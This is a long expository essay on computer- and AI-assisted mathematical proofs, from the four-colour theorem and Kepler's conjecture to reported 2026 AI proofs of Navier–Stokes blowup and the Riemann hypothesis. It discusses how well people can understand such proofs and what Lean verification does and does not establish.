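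Tymoczko illustrated this with a Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, and other Martians can read them. Later Simon only announces results, saying that he has verified the proofs but they are too long to include. The other Martians come to trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of step, except that people have better grounds for trusting computers.

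Secco and Pereira describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller answered that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In Teller's view, a proof he could not follow might still be a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculation was partly empirical but denied that this was new, since a person who calculates also depends on eyes, memory and pencil marks. The proof's history supports them. The best-known error in Appel and Haken's proof, which Ulrich Schmidt found in the 1980s and Appel and Haken corrected, was in the part that people had checked by hand. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

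Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in 1998. When someone halfway through a long proof relies on a step they proved earlier, memory only keeps the result available, and they do not use it as evidence that the step is true. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge thought that learning something from another person can work the same way. He held that people may accept what a rational source tells them unless they have a reason to doubt it, and he extended this to computers. On this view, Appel and Haken's program did their reasoning for them, and they knew the theorem by reason alone.

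Burge later called part of his view of testimony "a large mistake", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, because people have to hear or read testimony, so what they learn from it always depends a little on the senses. He still thinks that people are entitled to trust what others tell them. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's conclusion about the 1976 program because it automated steps that a person could have taken. They do not extend it to neural networks, whose workings people cannot follow, unless a transparent proof checker tests the output.

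These philosophers disagree about how people know that the theorem is true, but none of their answers explains why it is true. A person who accepts the theorem because they trust a computer's result has no better idea why four colours are enough than a person who heard it from a friend.

### Ninety-nine authors

Scientists rely on each other in much the same way. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. None of them could have revised the theory that the results might overturn, and most theorists could not have done the experiment.

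Hardwig asks who knows the result. One answer is that a single physicist can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that only the community knows it, which keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence, but applies it to a group.

Whether the group also understands the result depends on how its members' knowledge fits together. Perhaps no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but if the airline wants a longer wing, the engineers can work out together what else has to change. They can do this because someone understands each part, and people who work on neighbouring parts know how those parts affect each other. Alison Hills's account treats dealing with new cases as a large part of understanding, so we can reasonably say that the team understands the aircraft even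 though no member does.

Suppose 137 volunteers each spend a year checking one of the largest configurations in the 1997 proof. If they all report success, the group has checked these cases without a computer. A group can understand more than its members when they understand different parts of an explanation. But each volunteer could tell the others only that their own configuration was reducible, so pooling their knowledge would produce a longer list of results and no explanation.

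### What mathematicians wanted

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. He thought people wanted to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports his later view that mathematics exists only in a living community "that spreads understanding".

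Thurston had a personal reason for saying this. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without complete proofs, and one of their examples was his work on geometrization, whose full proof he never published. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this.

He also wrote in his essay that experts had quickly come to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The proof Wiles had announced in 1993 contained a serious gap, which he did not repair until September 1994, with help from Richard Taylor. The experts were right that the approach would work, but understanding its main ideas had not shown them the gap. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, insisted that the ultimate goal was still proof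 in the written record.

Thurston was probably right about the four-colour theorem. Few mathematicians still doubted it after 1997, and after 2005 none had much reason to, but some kept looking for a better proof.

### Kepler's conjecture

Doubts about correctness mattered more with Kepler's conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. That stack fills about 74% of space. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the proof that Hales finished in 1998 with Samuel Ferguson as a long text and three major pieces of computer code. As in the four-colour proof, the text reduces infinitely many possibilities to a finite list, here of the patterns that spheres can form around a given sphere. The computer then shows that none of these patterns allows a denser packing than the grocer's.

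The journal's twelve exhausted referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

The later formal proof removed the remaining 1% of doubt. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that a computer can check its main argument in about five hours. That check excludes three large calculations, which Hales's team verified separately.

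### Why some proofs have to be long

Appel and Haken wondered whether the four-colour theorem has a short proof at all. Some theorems have none. If every provable statement with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols, for some formula f that a program can compute, a program could decide what is provable by testing every string up to that length, and Turing's result rules this out. The connection is easiest to see in a formal system that can describe how programs run and that never proves a falsehood about whether a program stops. Apply the search to the statement that a certain program P eventually stops. If P does stop, the system can prove this by writing out everything P does until then. If P never stops, the system has no proof that it does. The search would therefore reveal, for every program, whether it stops, so there is no such formula. (For systems that are merely consistent,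 the argument is slightly longer.)

This rules out every formula that a program can compute, however fast it grows. If f(n) is 10 to the power n, some provable statement has no proof that short. The same is true if f(n) is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below.

Kurt Gödel's work supplies an explicit example. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in this system with fewer than a googolplex symbols." A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, far more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. If G had a proof that short, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So G has no such proof, which makes it true. The system can also prove G, by checking every shorter string and finding that none is a proof of G, but any proof of G must contain at least a googolplex symbols.

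### Shorter proofs from new axioms and ideas

The argument that G is true took only a few sentences because it assumed that the system proves no falsehoods, which the system cannot prove about itself. Adding this assumption as an axiom gives a stronger system in which G has a short proof. In 1936 Gödel stated a general theorem of this kind, now called the speed-up theorem. For any formula that a program can compute, a suitable stronger system shortens some proofs by more than the formula specifies.

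Harvey Friedman found a more natural example than G, which was made for the purpose. In mathematics, a tree is a set of points joined by lines that can branch but never form a loop. Suppose someone draws a series of trees, the first with at most 11 points, the second with at most 12, and so on. Once the series reaches a certain fixed length, one tree must fit inside a later one. The usual axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this, but the number of symbols in the shortest such proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below it. The proof is short if axioms about infinite sets are also allowed.

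In practice, mathematicians shorten proofs by finding better ideas more often than by adding axioms. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed about 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824, although he had condensed it to save on printing. A short proof can also go unnoticed for a long time. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* mentions the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a computer proved in 1996 with a half-page proof that people had missed for 60 years.

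Whatever fixed system a person uses, then, some short statements have proofs in it, but none short enough to read in a lifetime. The same is true for a reader a billion times faster, so this limit is not specific to humans. People can still understand very well why a statement is true when its proofs in a given system are far too long to read, as they can with G. To show that a truth was beyond people for this reason, someone would have to rule out every short proof from any axioms people might come to accept.

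Even then, there might be nothing to understand. In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues studied whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Nobody knows why the colouring fails at exactly 7,825. There may be no reason apart from the cases themselves, in which case people are not failing to grasp an explanation.

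Nobody knows whether the four-colour theorem is like this. Edward Moore constructed a map in which every reducible configuration has a ring of at least 12 countries, so any proof by Appel and Haken's method must handle at least one configuration that large. A proof by another method might not need configurations. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

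## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026: correct but hard to learn from

A proof can be short enough to read and still be hard to learn from. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper, written by AI, that solves one of the best-known problems in mathematics. It is in ordinary prose and formulas, and someone who read five pages a day would finish it in five weeks. OpenAI also released a formal proof, which Lean accepted. Yet specialists who looked at the paper that month said they had learned very little from it.

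### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every small piece of the fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a piece of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it. Pressure (p) pushes fluid towards areas of lower pressure, viscosity (ν) is a kind of friction that evens out differences in speed, and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

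The question is whether viscosity always prevents a blow-up, in which a fluid starts out moving smoothly but its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Under its rules, an example of a blow-up counts even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

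OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that a smooth force acting within a limited region can make the top speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit as time approaches 1. The fluid's energy stays bounded throughout.

Without the word "smooth", the problem would be easy. A whirl could halve in width and height every time its speed doubles, and do this infinitely often before time 1. At each stage the volume falls to an eighth and the square of the speed rises fourfold, so the energy halves. We could satisfy the equations by defining f as whatever force keeps the whirl going, but in general this force also becomes infinite. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while the force and all its rates of change stay finite.

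### A shrinking whirl and its ripples

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the formal version.

In the solution, fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes upwards and downwards, like water in two drains placed back to back. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core of this flow becomes roughly ten times narrower, shorter and faster. Its volume falls about 1,000-fold and the square of its speed rises about 100-fold, so its energy falls about tenfold. Its height shrinks slightly more slowly than its width, so the core becomes ever more slender.

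Far from the axis, the fluid circles calmly and needs no outside force. Between the core and this calm region is a ring where the two flows do not match, and the force needed to join them would become infinite. The agents solved this by adding ripples there. A ripple's velocity averages zero, but it can still carry momentum. Suppose fluid moving outwards at speed 1 circles the axis 2 units faster than average, while fluid moving inwards at speed 1 circles 2 units slower. The outward speeds, 1 and −1, average zero, and so do the differences in circling speed, 2 and −2. But 1 × 2 and (−1) × (−2) are both 2, so both streams carry rotation outwards.

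With the right ripples, this transport replaces the part of the force that would have become infinite. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, the surrounding flow makes it grow, and viscosity then damps it. The ripples leave smaller errors, which repeated corrections reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

### What specialists missed

OpenAI's paper presents this picture at the start. A four-page physical description and an 18-page outline come before the proof. The paper also gives reasons for some of the choices in the proof. For example, the ripples would grow too little near the middle of a perfectly symmetrical core, so the agents made the flow slightly lopsided.

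This was not enough for the mathematicians interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complains that it does not identify which parts are important and which are routine, or show how its ideas connect. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University calls the paper terribly written. Buckmaster had been working on the same problem and was in a dispute with OpenAI, but he also criticized the papers he had rushed out himself.

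Seminar notes on a related method show the kind of help that the proof lacked. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to construct blow-ups by hand. Both OpenAI's team and Buckmaster's relied heavily on this method, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, although the survey of earlier work in OpenAI's paper does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, by their collaborator Laín-Sanclemente (2026), explains the method in nine steps, using a simpler two-dimensional fluid.

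The idea is to build the flow from infinitely many layers, each much finer than the last, so that each layer makes the next one grow. Subtracting the equations for the first n − 1 layers from those for the first n leaves equations for layer n alone. According to the notes, this does not make the problem easier, because each new equation is at least as hard as the original. But if each layer has almost no effect on itself, we can drop the term for that effect and let the outside force absorb the small error. Each layer's equation is then linear and far easier to solve. The notes also mark the steps that some problems do not need.

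Someone who reads the notes learns where the difficulty lies and which step overcomes it. The notes don't affect whether the nine steps are correct, and a proof checker wouldn't need them.

Readers can often ask a human author for this kind of help. Tao (2026) describes how Buckmaster explained some key ideas from his team's work by telephone. Buckmaster's team had proved blow-ups for several related equations, also with a great deal of help from AI, and had then spent weeks rewriting the arguments. OpenAI's paper had no human author who could explain its ideas in this way. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the proof, far too many for a reader to search.

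### Bad writing or hard mathematics?

One way to find out how much of the difficulty came from the writing is to rewrite the paper. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, rewrote it in two parts. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covers the shrinking core and its surroundings. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), which came out in November, covers the ripples. Lei and Ren aim to be readable and claim no original mathematics.

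Some of the difficulty was avoidable. Lei and Ren added a simplified model that makes the core of the proof easier to understand. They matched the ripples to the whole imbalance at once, whereas OpenAI's paper starts with only its largest part. They also worked out the pressure once per round of corrections, without the original's intermediate calculations.

But the readable version is longer than the original, with two parts that fill more than 280 pages. Lei and Ren divide the distance from the axis into at least eleven intervals, and the flow serves a different purpose in each. In one interval the vertical motion stops, and another leaves room for later corrections. Five quantities, each added up over all distances from the axis, must also have the right values, and Lei and Ren have to restore those values after changing the flow. Good writing can explain why each interval is there, but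 the construction still needs them all, so it stays complicated however well it is written. Somebody may find a simpler construction.

Soon after the release, Gamburd (2026) noted in the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had yet said publicly that they had read OpenAI's paper in full. By November, Lei and Ren had written out the whole argument and changed parts of it while keeping it valid. Changing a proof in this way is better evidence of understanding than repeating it, because it requires knowing what each part is for. So humans could understand this proof, although it took specialists weeks of work to make it readable.

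### What Lean had checked

Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, even before anyone had understood the paper, because Lean had accepted the formal proof, which Gamburd says is 616,000 lines long. It was natural to assume that Lean had checked the paper's argument step by step.

On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that it had not. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a small example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The team gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong. Anyone who relied on its factorisation would calculate p(0) as −1, when it is 1.

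The team then found places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. One difference is in an estimate for the solution of an equation that the proof relies on. To bound the solution and its first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The Lean code uses m + 5, which is a stronger assumption, so its estimate is weaker.

This mismatch looks harmless, because a reader can check the written version directly. Both arguments break the function into waves, one for each point of a square grid, and add up a bound for each wave. In the paper, the bound at distance n from the centre is about 1/n³. The number of grid points at roughly that distance is proportional to n, so their total contribution is proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the estimate works. The extra derivative in the code reduces each bound to about 1/n⁴, which is smaller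 than the argument needs.

In the other example, the paper and the code differ more. The paper limits the effect of pressure as part of an argument that two solutions must be identical. The code proves a different limit, which involves an extra quantity, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two limits are hard to compare. They say that Lean's check of the code does not show the paper's proof to be right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

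They also explain how such differences arise. An AI system that writes a formal proof keeps revising it until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Lean does not compare the steps with the paper's, so the system can succeed with a proof that uses different steps. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to replace it.

OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody in this exchange argued that the theorem is false.

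However, mathematicians want to learn from the paper, not from 616,000 lines of code. The published explanation can contain a mistake even if the theorem is true and its formal proof is valid. Lean would not detect that mistake, and a reader who followed the explanation would have a false idea of why the theorem is true.

AI-written papers do contain such mistakes. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on the day Hansen's team published its study. It withdrew three the next day, according to The Indian Express, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. About 42% of the main results in the remaining manuscripts had formal proofs. For Navier–Stokes, Lei and Ren's work provides some of the missing assurance because they wrote out the paper's argument, not the code's. Their version differs from the original in places, so it is not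 a line-by-line check.

### Reading the formal statement

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended, and a mistake in one condition can make the theorem worthless. Suppose the statement required the force to be smooth before time 1 but not at time 1. The shrinking whirl would then be a valid example even though its force becomes infinite, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

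People also have to check the definitions the statement uses. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. This is convenient for programmers and causes no contradiction, but a formula can therefore be true for a reason the reader does not expect. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, told The Indian Express that people can prove "junk" theorems in Lean, and that a bug in its core could let it accept invalid reasoning.

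Still, OpenAI's theorem takes up less than a page, so a specialist who knows both fluid mechanics and Lean can compare it with the formal version condition by condition.

### Later proofs

Some AI proofs are easier to learn from. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question after reading only a small part of the input, an ordinary computer can answer it for most inputs without reading vastly more. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, said that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it within weeks. Both this proof and the Navier–Stokes proof came from AI and passed Lean's check, so neither fact explains why the Navier–Stokes proof was harder to learn from. The comparison also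 can't show that the quality of the writing made the difference, because the two theorems may need ideas of very different difficulty.

Other AI proofs are far longer. Yang–Mills theory is a framework that underlies much of particle physics, and OpenAI's proof that it has a sound mathematical basis is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that the company at first let only a committee of five physicists decide what to do with the proof.

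On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. In their solution, the fluid blows up from its own motion, without any outside force. They also relied heavily on AI.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks this result and two others from the same day by how well "digested" they were. The first is a proof about fluids without viscosity, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written up in a form people can read. The new Navier–Stokes proof is second. The last is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released as computer code without an ordinary paper.

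## The Riemann hypothesis: shortening a proof nobody could read

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis before Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026. Number theorists had long assumed it in many of their theorems, and they hoped a proof would explain it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard told the New York Times, according to Hindustan Times. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and admitted that he did not yet follow all of the argument. Within two weeks, other people had cut the code to 76,000 lines and explained one part of the argument in six pages.

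### Primes, zeros and waves

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how evenly the primes lie along the number line. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most 550, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of x. Similarly, the number of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 500,000 by a few hundred.

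Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) introduces this function as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is any number above 1. For s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same total. The factor for 2 is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which is 4/3, and the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …, which is 9/8. Multiplying these two out gives one term for every number built only from 2s and 3s, such as 1/36 for 6. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so all the factors together produce every term of the sum once. The factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 already give 1.595.

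Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) states it, is that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part 1/2, the wave's height grows like √x. If a zero had real part 0.6, its wave would grow like x to the power 0.6. At x = 10²⁰, the first is 10¹⁰ and the second is 10¹², a hundred times as large. A single zero with real part greater than 1/2 would therefore make the primes much less evenly distributed than heads in a series of coin tosses.

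### Seventeen million lines and three minutes

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. He wrote that he had steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote, he said he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a minute for sixteen hours a day would take about fifty years.

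The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their post on the Lean community blog, explains what they checked. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, and two of these come with formal proofs that they never accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

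Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran some of these checks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one checker took just over three minutes and another took about 28 minutes. Referees had spent years on the far shorter proof of Kepler's conjecture and could not certify it.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another's work need not be circular. The part of Lean that does the checking is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. The checker also only applies fixed rules, unlike an AI model.

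On the same day, Alessandro Masullo announced a second proof of the hypothesis, which ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* describes as entirely human. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the manuscript is 940 pages long and a specialist could read it in a year, but experts are sceptical of it and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. By contrast, mathematicians were almost certain that the first proof was correct, even though nobody could read it.

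The 17 million lines of code are real, but the length of the written version of Alpöge's proof was a joke, as he explained on 23 November. Many reports mention that this version has more than 250,000 pages, a figure that is useless as a measure of the argument. Alpöge finds large numbers funny and had set out to make the text as long as possible, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He had expected readers to notice the joke from the absurdly pedantic wording of the first theorem.

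### Many divisors and a small number

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution is a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold root, there are at most ten solutions.

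Stepanov found repeated roots by using derivatives, which whole numbers do not have. But repeated division can limit a list of primes in a similar way. The more times each prime divides a number of limited size, the fewer primes the list can have. Suppose a positive whole number below a million is divisible by every prime on a list. The list can have at most seven primes, because the product of the first eight is 9,699,690. If the number is also divisible by the square of every prime on the list, the list can have at most four, because 2² × 3² × 5² × 7² × 11² is more than five million.

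Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, found the same tension at the centre of the new proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step explanation of the core argument. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and this limits how many primes of a certain kind there can be. The objects come from the theory of elliptic curves and from theta functions, which have many symmetries.

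To get enough divisibility, the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For primes up to x, it has about √x links, or about a thousand when x is 1,000,000. Because x can be any size, the chain can be arbitrarily long, so the proof cannot handle the links one at a time and needs a general argument that covers them all.

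Someone who has followed the example with primes below a million knows why an object with many divisors and a limited size would be useful, but not why such objects exist. Showing that they exist takes up most of the proof.

### Cutting the code

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the other, for people who want to read the argument, has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers he ran on the compact edition had accepted it by 26 November.

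At one line a minute, the compact edition would take eleven weeks to read instead of fifty years, although the theorem had not changed in those five days. The length of a proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, and the first proof found can be far longer than the shortest. Logicians have proved lower limits on proof length for some theorems in fixed formal systems, but nobody has found one showing that every proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for a person to follow. Alpöge said that his code was "full of garbage". He thinks that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary, and that the hypothesis "should be easy" once mathematicians have a better way to look at it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) likewise concludes that the length of the code need not reflect the complexity of the reasoning.

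Lines of code are also a rough measure of difficulty. The 76,000 lines do not include Mathlib, which the proof uses throughout, just as a research paper leaves out what its readers learned at university. Sernau's edition for readers is four times as long as the compact one, because a person may need several more lines to see the purpose of a line that a checker accepts at once.

Other people wrote the argument out in ordinary mathematical language. The main versions up to early December differ in what they leave out as well as in length:

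| Version | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's code, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | An explanation for readers |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau's edition for readers, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | An account in ordinary prose |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | An account in ordinary prose |
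| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Olga Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | The hardest estimate |

Only a complete proof lowers the upper limit. Holtz's note is the shortest version because it leaves the hardest part to the code, so it does not show that six pages are enough to explain why the hypothesis is true.

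### Holtz's six pages

In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, replaces the hypothesis with a condition on primes that is easier to work with, and derives the hypothesis from it. The condition concerns a weighted sum over inert primes. A prime is inert in a larger number system if it does not factor there. For example, if we allow numbers such as 2 + i, where i² = −1, then 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i) × (2 − i). But 7 still does not factor, so it is inert. The inert primes in this system are those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

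MeteoWeb (2026) calls the condition the fourth-power criterion and describes it in outline. Holtz evaluates the weighted sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³. This weight is roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so each sample stands for the stretch of numbers that follows it. From 10⁴ to 11⁴, for example, the gap is 4,641 and the weight is 4,000. If the resulting average stays below T to the power 2 + ε, for every positive ε, the Riemann hypothesis is true. The 2 is what one would expect if T is the largest j in the average, because j² is the square root of j⁴.

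The proof that this condition is enough works by contradiction. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. Its wave would grow like x to the power 0.6, so its peaks would eventually exceed an upper limit that grows only slightly faster than √x. An upper limit alone is enough because a wave of this kind cannot keep swinging lower without also swinging higher.

Two things could hide the wave. The first is that the samples might miss its peaks, since fourth powers lie further and further apart. But the waves lengthen faster than the gaps between samples. The zero closest to the real line has an imaginary part of about 14.1, and its wave repeats each time x grows by 56%. From 100⁴ to 101⁴, x grows by only 4%, so there are about eleven samples in each wave. Zeros with larger imaginary parts produce shorter waves, but the samples eventually become dense enough for any given wave.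 Holtz proves the exact version of this with the Mellin transform, which separates a function into such waves.

The other danger is that the wave might cancel out of the sum. Holtz can multiply the terms of the sum by different patterns of plus and minus signs. A known result, a quadratic large sieve, shows that the wave does not cancel for at least one suitable pattern.

Holtz says in the abstract that the note does not prove that the average stays below the ceiling. Proving this requires the theta lifts and involves most of the difficulty. A reader of the six pages can follow why the ceiling would be enough, but has to rely on the Lean proof that it holds.

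The four-colour proof also combines a short overview with a part that only a computer has checked, but that part is a list of cases. The part that Holtz leaves to the computer contains general ideas, such as the tension between divisibility and size, which mathematicians may still be able to explain.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, divides the proof in the same place. The first part uses number theory to derive an upper bound on a sum over primes throughout certain long stretches of numbers. The rest uses analysis to show that such a bound rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. This also rules out zeros with real part below 1/2, because the zeta function's symmetry means that any zero on one side would have a mirror image on the other. Proof checkers have separately confirmed that the bound implies the hypothesis,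 so nearly all the remaining difficulty for readers is in the first part.

### Poor explanation or too much complexity

The mathematician Daniel Litt says readers may fail to understand a proof because nobody has explained it well, or because it is so complex that a lifetime is not long enough to understand it. These cases are hard to tell apart when a proof first appears, but rewriting it should help distinguish them. If the proof was poorly explained, each good rewrite should make it easier to understand. If the complexity is unavoidable, rewrites should stop helping at some point, while the proof is still too complex for anyone to understand.

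The results of the first two weeks suggest that the proof was unreadable because it was poorly explained. Nearly all of the original code was unnecessary, and the last part of the argument is now short enough to read in an afternoon. But the easiest cuts usually come first, and nobody has yet done the same for the theta lifts. Making a proof readable can also make it longer, as happened when Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof.

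Some mathematicians blamed Alpöge for the poor explanation. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of Montreal said that Alpöge should have prepared a more detailed presentation first, according to UA.News' *Anthropic mathematician claims AI-assisted Riemann hypothesis proof*. But waiting would have delayed Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz, who could start only because the code was public. Together with others, they achieved more in two weeks than one person would probably have done alone.

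Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Litt's image of a library of every possible book, like the one Daniel Dennett imagined. In Calegari's version, Alpöge found the volume with the proof and took it off the shelf, but did not claim to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari tells students that the goal is understanding. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

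*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine's proof does not become mathematics until people have extracted its ideas, criticised them and made them part of human understanding. This reasonably describes what mathematicians value but underrates what they can do with a theorem before they understand its proof.

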